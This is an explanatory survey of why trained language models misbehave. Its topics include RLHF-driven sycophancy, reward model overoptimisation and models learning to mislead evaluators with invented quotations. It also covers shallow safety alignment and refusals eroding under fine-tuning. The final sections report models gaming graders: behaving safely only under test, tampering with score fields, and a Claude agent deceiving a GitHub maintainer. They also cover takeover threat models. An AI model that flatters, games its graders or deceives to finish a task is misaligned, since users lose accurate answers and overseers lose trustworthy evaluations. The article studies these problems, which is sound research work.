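A stronger KL penalty would reduce the flattery. With $\beta = 1$ the model would flatter only 23% of the time. A strong penalty also weakens what the model learns from good comparisons, but unevenly. If raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, and the starting model is right half the time, training with $\beta = 1$ still raises its accuracy to 90%. A strong penalty therefore works fairly well when raters lean slightly towards flattery and strongly towards correctness, but badly on questions where they strongly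 prefer the flattering answer or cannot tell which answer is correct.

The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to 7% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 36% with $\beta = 0.05$.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. Take a request $x$ that reveals a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the notation used here, their result is:

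$$P_{\mathrm{new}}(A=1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[A(x,y),\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the change in how often the model endorses the false belief. Sycophancy rises when the covariance is positive, which happens when endorsing answers tend to have larger values of $\exp(r/\beta)$ than correcting ones. Otherwise it stays the same or falls. Under a weak KL penalty, the exponential puts most of the weight on the highest scores, so a few endorsing answers with very high scores can raise sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

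The theory also shows that raters can prefer agreement most of the time without producing the bias, because a few firm rejections of flattery can outweigh many mild preferences for it. The effect of light optimisation depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged over pairs of answers. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so light training would reduce sycophancy.

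Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor sycophantic answers. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with the reward models. The answers that gave in scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had an instruction-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the one they kept became more sycophantic on the prompts where giving in had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

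On most prompts, the reward models scored true answers higher and harder optimisation helped, so more optimisation does not always widen the gap. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to keep sycophancy at its starting level. In the 55% example, that penalty would be 0.2 points. They have not tested it in a full training run, and it requires a detector that identifies such answers during training. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

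### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between reward models and the judgements they learn to predict. Human labels would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward models' scores kept improving.

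Two formulas fitted the curves. One is for reinforcement learning, and the other is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward, and $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. $a$ reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the gain falls back to zero when $d$ is twice its best value, and in the second, when $d$ is about 2.7 times its best value. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to 60,000.

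Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. Adding or strengthening a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. It only kept the model from moving as far, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Later work extended the curves to current methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely move a model, given $M$ comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

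$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL distance. The safe distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to $K$, whether the developer starts from a thousand or a million.

In *Over Optimization*, Lambert considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. Developers can reduce it by training several reward models and trusting a high score only when they agree. If one model happens to overrate an odd phrase, the others probably don't. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which such ensembles, and other cautious scoring methods, limited the damage.

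But an ensemble offers little protection against a preference that the raters really have. If all the reward models learn from people who like flattery, they will all score it highly, and their agreement will be misleading. Gao and colleagues explicitly leave this second gap out of their experiment, because its gold reward was correct by definition. Their curves are good evidence that developers should limit optimisation and refresh their data, but they don't show whether raters approve of the right things.

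### Whether raters prefer flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first provided evidence on the raters themselves in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when they claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

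The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better written, and estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

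The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on these comparisons, had a larger bias in some cases. Sharma and colleagues tested it on common misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user. It scored that answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so some of their errors may have come from not knowing the right answer rather than from preferring agreement.

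Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, repetition of mistakes decreased. The models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggested a second source of sycophancy.

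A larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters' bias towards agreeable answers is real but modest. It separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since a user who is right deserves to hear it. In three sets of human comparisons, the most common result was a tie on agreeableness, which occurred in 40% to 70% of pairs. Among the other pairs, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. The 55% in the worked example is therefore realistic, although many of these choices favoured agreement with users who were right.

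The datasets differed most on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values among raters from five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who shares the misconception will favour the answer that repeats it. The contrast fits that conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The contrast does suggest that developers can reduce the bias by changing who rates the answers and what raters are asked to judge, which favours the repair view.

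### Where sycophancy enters training

If training on human approval were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should appear or grow sharply during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a version from every training stage: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The table shows the three models' average scores. Higher scores mean more sycophancy, and 50% would be neutral on the second test.

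| What the test measures | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating or failing to challenge a user who asks for advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of instruction tuning, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. The largest late increase was 11.7 points on the opinion test. It came from OLMo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which used no human preferences.

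These results are the best evidence against treating approval as the sole cause, but approval may still have shaped the instruction data indirectly, since much of that data came from larger models that had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the makers of those larger models have not disclosed how they trained them. Preferred answers also scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three model families. The findings fit the amplification formula fairly well if instruction tuning sets a high starting rate of sycophancy and whether preference training then raises it depends on that training's data and strength.

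Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and reached a partly different conclusion. Base models rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained model did. This is hard to reconcile with the 68% in the table's first row.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Base models often write malformed conversations, and Yang and colleagues had to filter these out. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval, the test behind the first row, changes the timing and the strength of the user's objection together. Researchers usually score such tests with AI judges that nobody has compared with human perceptions of sycophancy. Current scores are more useful for comparing versions of a model under one test than for estimating how often a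 product flatters its users.

Developers can also reduce sycophancy without changing the training data. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far the wording of a claim shifted six models' answers. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. The effect fell to nearly zero when the models were told to consider how they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, and they still responded to real evidence. If changing the prompt can do this, the models can still disagree with users.

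### Errors that raters miss

A careful rater can notice flattery, but errors that raters can't see are a worse problem for RLHF because training then rewards whatever keeps them hidden. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, paid them more for correct judgements, and gave them three minutes per question or ten per program.

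After RLHF, these evaluators' approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they had not become lazier.

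The models had become more persuasive. One invented quotations and economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and an evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The models' programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

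When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. It also offers a solution for mathematics and code, where developers now use automatic checks heavily. But the checks have to be thorough. The original reward for programs was also automatic, and it gave the model credit for passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code.

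The models had about 7 billion parameters and are long outdated, and three minutes is little time to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words. Giving raters more time would presumably help. But Casper and colleagues describe earlier work in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, which suggests that more time would not be enough on hard tasks.

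Many researchers therefore want AI models to assist the raters. A model can split a task into smaller parts, write test cases or criticise an answer. Two models can also debate while a person judges. These methods address the problem directly by making hidden errors easier to see. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few researchers had tried them on the kind of subtle errors that RLHF produces.

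Another of their experiments shows why that omission matters. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had spotted flawed code almost perfectly when the model was deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model's errors. An assistant itself trained on human approval might also produce criticism that is convincing but wrong.

### Raters who disagree

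Approval is harder to interpret when raters want different things. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63–77%, both among raters and between raters and researchers. Standard RLHF treats this disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

Training on the approval of many raters can produce answers that none of them wanted. Suppose an answer may include a compliment, a disclaimer and a follow-up question. One-third of raters don't want the compliment, one-third don't want the disclaimer and one-third don't want the question, but each group wants the other two. When two answers differ in just one of these additions, two-thirds of raters prefer the answer that has it, so the reward model adds about 0.7 points for each addition. If the starting model includes each addition half the time, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model includes each about 99.9% of the time.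 Nearly every answer has all three, so each rater almost always gets one they didn't want.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value one kind of answer at 1, and value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The second kind is worth four times as much on average, but it loses 60% of comparisons, so RLHF teaches the model to avoid it.

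More data of the same kind or a larger reward model will not solve this, because the preferences themselves conflict. Developers could model groups of raters separately, or combine their judgements by a fairer rule than majority vote. They could also adapt the product to each user, which would remove the need for a single compromise. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They added information to the prompt and did not train a model on one person's preferences, but their result suggests that a product fitted more closely to its user may also be less likely to correct them.

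### Experts and rubrics in place of approval

The remaining reply is to score answers against rubrics written by experts instead of asking raters which answer they like. A medical rubric might require the answer to name a dangerous drug interaction, whether or not the patient wants to hear it. Rubrics address errors that ordinary raters would miss, and they force a developer to settle disagreements openly instead of leaving them to a majority vote. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to base training on explicit rules.

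Rubrics can reintroduce the bias if they reward the wrong qualities. From a list of 3,602 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that either stressed or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that stressed them.

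That is a small effect, given that the researchers picked the values for their tendency to cause it. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. On this evidence, a rubric is a clear improvement over raw approval for questions that experts can anticipate, provided it rewards correction as well as kindness. It helps less with open-ended personal advice, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. A model may also still learn to satisfy the judge rather than meet the standard.

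## The view that alignment training changes only a thin layer

The third explanation is that training on a grader's scores leaves most of the model more or less unchanged, so even a perfect grader would not be enough. On this view, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, skills and a large stock of ways to talk, good and bad, and post-training mostly changes which of these appear. Those that no longer appear are still in the model, and an unusual prompt or some further training can bring them back.

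The mathematics of RLHF gives the idea some support, since the training only re-weights answers that the starting model could already write. But re-weighting can be drastic, and the formula doesn't show how easily the suppressed answers return, so researchers have had to test that by experiment.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples, about three-quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, raters found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's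 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%.

These results were striking in 2023, but they measured raters' preferences, which depend heavily on style. The safety results were less impressive. Thirteen training examples showed the assistant declining a bad request in whole or in part, which was enough to teach the model to refuse, but not reliably. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

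Objective tests gave the hypothesis less support. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning kept rising as they added post-training examples, and that models could also learn to use new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that changing only the last step of the computation, which turns a model's internal state into words, was enough to make a pretrained model safe and non-toxic, but not to match the aligned model in mathematics or truthfulness. The hypothesis is therefore best supported for refusals, which is a concern for developers who rely on them.

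Part of the dispute was about words. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" well enough to test the claim. They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

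Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $T$ is the task and $\delta$ is the target score. $P$ is a program that can use the model and may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. $C$ is the length of the shortest such program that reaches the target. Under the hypothesis, many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

A program of just 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems, where the unadapted pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But the best mathematics score from the pretrained SmolLM3 3B required a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, about a kilobyte was enough to bring the models close to their best. Post-training therefore did much more than change the tone, since it allowed far shorter programs to bring out existing abilities. The contrast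 is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the models' post-training had included training data for these same tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure refusals or honesty.

### Characters learned in pretraining

A newer version of the view is about character rather than format. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail fault, that a model in an unfamiliar situation fell back on what it had read about AIs. The three Anthropic researchers are unsure how complete the persona selection model is, and want more work on how it depends on a model's size and training.

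In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for such characters inside OLMo 3 7B. They had the model write as someone with a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and then as someone without it. The average difference in the model's internal activity gave them a direction for the trait, and adding that direction to the activity made the trait stronger. They could extract usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these still worked on the final post-trained model. The researchers conclude that, for a given trait, post-training "only tunes its volume", and that preference training does most of the weakening. They found similar results in Apertus 8B.

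That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment shows that researchers can still bring out the trait by steering the model along the direction, but not that the trait will appear in the product unprompted. The earliest directions were also only loosely similar to the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical), so pretraining kept changing them long after they first appeared.

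If the view is right, developers should start shaping an assistant's character before alignment training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes doing so from the start of pretraining, and warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many people's writing may inherit values that nobody intended.

### The first words of an answer

The best-known evidence for a thin layer comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which examined where in an answer safety training has its effect. The study compared the pretrained and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, it measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

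The aligned models' refusals were formulaic. Llama began 96.1% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its refusals with "I am unable". When the researchers made the pretrained Llama model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even without safety training. The pretrained Gemma model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how to continue a refusal once it had begun.

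This gives training a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring their product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning puts little pressure on the second factor, because it scores only answers that the model writes. Once the model always opens with a refusal, it is rarely penalized for what would have followed a different opening. Instruction data has the same gap, since people don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then stops.

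The KL penalty may add to the problem by favoring changes to the opening words of a response. Suppose the starting model opens with a refusal 5% of the time and reliably completes any refusal it begins. Raising the probability of that opening to 1 and leaving the later words alone would make it always refuse, with a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3 nats. Changing the later words too would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

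Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer another reason why alignment training mostly affects the early tokens of a response. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. They prove that a model already nearly certain of the later words of a refusal learns almost nothing from them. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, however, those probabilities were around 50%, which leaves the push at half its maximum, so this can explain only part of the concentration in early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get the strongest signal under supervised training, RLHF and direct preference training because every later prediction depends on them.

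This evidence concerns refusals of plainly harmful requests, so it doesn't show that a model's honesty or its obedience to a system prompt depends on its opening words. The models Qi studied answered immediately, but many current models reason first. A model trained with OpenAI's deliberative alignment reasons about a policy before it answers, so the first words of its answer may matter much less.

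Further training can also make the change deeper. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and trained the aligned Llama model on them together with ordinary requests. The model then differed from the pretrained model much further into its answers. It had continued a harmful start in roughly half of the tests before this training, and did so in fewer than 5% afterwards. Its general helpfulness barely changed. On three models, a later method described in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as standard preference training did, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

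These results support the repair view, since they trace the shallowness to missing training examples that developers can supply. But a model that can still refuse well into an answer may not keep that ability after further fine-tuning. Qi's retrained model was more resistant to later fine-tuning on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to training on harmful data. Other researchers accept that the decision whether to refuse will come early in the reply, and try to improve that decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request, which then controls the rest of the reply.

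### Drift back towards pretraining

Another proposed mechanism concerns the amount of data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a trained model to springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it has learned from. A larger dataset makes a stiffer spring. When further training pulls on the whole chain, the weak springs stretch most:

$$|D_{\mathrm{pre}}| \cdot \Delta_{\mathrm{pre}} \approx |D_{\mathrm{align}}| \cdot \Delta_{\mathrm{align}}$$

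Here $|D|$ is the size of the pretraining or alignment dataset, and $\Delta$ is how far the disturbance moves the model away from that dataset. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the same disturbance would move the model 10,000 times further from its alignment data than from its pretraining data. The researchers derive this by treating a language model as a program for compressing text, which devotes less capacity to the smaller dataset when it cannot fit everything.

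The derivation assumes the model learned from all the datasets together, but developers train in sequence, with alignment last, and recent training can have a disproportionate influence for its size. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. The law is therefore better read as a hypothesis about real models than as a result about them.

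They tested it in two ways. To test what they call resistance, they saved versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on text written by later ones, and the reverse. Training a later version on an earlier version's text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case). This is indirect evidence, because the two directions used different texts and the earlier version's text may have been easier to predict. None of the comparisons tested a return to the pretrained model.

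The other test was for rebound. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, and then on a smaller number of examples of its opposite. Models given more of the first training showed the behaviour more strongly at first but lost it faster, and the decline then levelled off. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial decline was faster in the larger ones. More pretraining data had the same effect on TinyLlama, a small open model.

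Rebound would make fragile behaviour harder to fix with more of the same training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. But the experiment trained models directly towards the opposite behaviour, so it can't distinguish a return to pretraining from successful learning of the new examples. Training on a customer's harmless data would be a fairer test of drift.

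Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B during fine-tuning on harmless data. They compared each step with two reference directions, one from training the model to be safer and one from training it on unsafe answers. The weights moved steadily in the unsafe direction and hardly at all along the safe one. If the model were simply springing back to its state before alignment, one might have expected it to move backwards along the safe direction. Safety also declined unevenly. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the first, fast part of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. A small loss of safety early in fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to later losses.

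### Refusal signals that lose out

Fine-tuning could weaken refusals by erasing what the model knows about harm, or by stopping that knowledge from affecting the answer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B before and after a small amount of benign fine-tuning that sharply reduced refusals. They converted each model's internal state after each layer into scores for the next token, then compared tokens that typically open refusals with tokens that typically open compliant answers. The refusal margin is the best score among the refusal tokens minus the best score among the compliance tokens, so a positive margin means that the top refusal token outscores the top compliance token.

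In the safe model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher.

The researchers then copied the safe model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, but this doesn't show that the last layer is responsible. Almost no computation follows that layer, so copying its state was bound to carry over nearly the whole result. Better evidence comes from a separate measurement, in which Guo and colleagues estimated how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in its weights. Fine-tuning raised that sensitivity 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

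They also found that refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough after the smallest fine-tuning run, and starting the answer with an apology helped considerably even without training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge behind refusals had survived. It may have, but the pretrained models in Qi's study also became much safer when their answers began with an apology, and LIMA learned from 13 examples to refuse most sensitive requests. Quick recovery might therefore reflect what pretraining taught about refusals rather than anything left over from safety training, though either explanation is consistent with the thin-layer view.

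*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds a different kind of evidence for this view. The researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through a model's answer and examined the model's internal state at that point. They could use this state to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker at the last word of the answer itself. The models' internal states apparently contained information that an answer was harmful even while the models continued to write it.

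### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

The word "layer" suggests a part that could be removed or protected separately. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. During later training, these directions amplified the effects of harmful examples and of mathematics problems alike. Removing the directions from training on a mixture of the two reduced harm only with a matching loss of mathematical skill. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping patterns of internal activity.

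The result from Ponkshe and colleagues seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that a single direction accounted for about half of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with about a quarter for science questions. The two findings are compatible if a few directions strongly influence refusals and also serve other purposes. In that case, the change from alignment training is small but not separate from the model's other functions, so a developer can't simply lock the safety-related weights while a customer trains the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions, so a more complicated kind of separation remains possible.

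### Larger models and a fair test

Nearly all the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Guo and colleagues call it an open question whether their mechanism persists in frontier models, and they didn't test models trained with full RLHF. The rebound trend was tested only up to 7 billion parameters. Large developers also use far more post-training than these experiments did. Qi's word-by-word comparison requires a model's pretrained version, so outsiders can't repeat it on Claude or GPT models, but they could on large open models whose makers publish both the pretrained and aligned versions.

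Almost any behaviour has some precedent in pretraining data, so the view can easily become too loose to test. Its testable claim is that trained behaviour is much easier to undo than to instil. A large model would refute this if it returned to its intended behaviour after a bad start at any point in an answer, and if that behaviour survived ordinary further training and took about as much data to remove as to teach. Ji's account makes a more specific prediction, that larger models revert faster. A family of models in which the larger ones kept their trained behaviour longer would be strong evidence against it. OpenAI's beneficial-traits study offers tentative evidence that broad training can make good behaviour more durable, but its fine-tuning test lacked a matched comparison model.

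## The view that models learn to satisfy the grader

The last of the four explanations is that training on scores tends to teach models to pursue scores. Training can change a model deeply and durably and still teach it the wrong thing. A model that behaves well throughout training may have learned to do what its grader rewards rather than what its developer intends. Such a model would behave well wherever it expected a grader to check its work, but nobody could be sure how it would behave elsewhere.

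The fourth view goes further than the complaint about human approval. It holds that a capable model infers that it is being graded and what the grader rewards, then acts accordingly. By contrast, a model can flatter people just because training rewarded flattery, without any notion that raters exist. More careful raters would not fully solve the problem, because the model would still be trying to get a good rating from them.

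### Why high scores could become the aim

Ajeya Cotra made this argument in 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagined a company that trains one model on a wide range of computer work and scores it partly with human ratings. The raters sometimes make mistakes, such as marking down an honest report of a disappointing result. A model that understood its own training could score higher by doing what raters reward than by always being honest. Cotra called this "playing the training game". If the company catches a deception and trains against it, the model may learn to be honest or may learn only to avoid the kinds of deception that get caught.

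When a grader makes errors, the reward favors a model that follows the grader over one that follows the developer's intention. Suppose the grader departs from that intention on 2 tasks in 100. The two models behave identically on the other 98 and earn the same reward, but the model that follows the grader scores higher on the remaining two. If the developer corrects three-quarters of the grader's errors, that advantage shrinks to one task in 200 but doesn't reverse. With a perfect grader, the reward favors neither model.

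But reward isn't the only influence on a model. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, and a KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. Reasoning about a grader also takes effort, and on many tasks it gains too little reward to be worthwhile. Whether a small, steady advantage in reward outweighs these factors is an empirical question, and probably depends on how long training lasts and how often the grader is wrong.

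Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, made a similar case at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton see RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards models for scoring well rather than for actually helping. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator appears to be looking for.

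Christiano's main worry is an AI takeover rather than faulty products. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. That forecast depends on much more than how developers grade their models, and no experiment on current products could confirm it.

One of Christiano's examples also fits the argument only loosely. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub and invented a second user to persuade the maintainer that it was acceptable. The agent was willing to deceive someone to finish its task, but the maintainer wasn't grading the agent, so the case doesn't show that it was pursuing a score.

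### Cheating with and without a grader in mind

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the developer did not intend. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training environments with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. They learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how likely their answers were to be correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could access. In some cases their ordinary performance scores stayed level or improved as the cheating spread, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it. Several of these habits were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had learned them from another model's examples.

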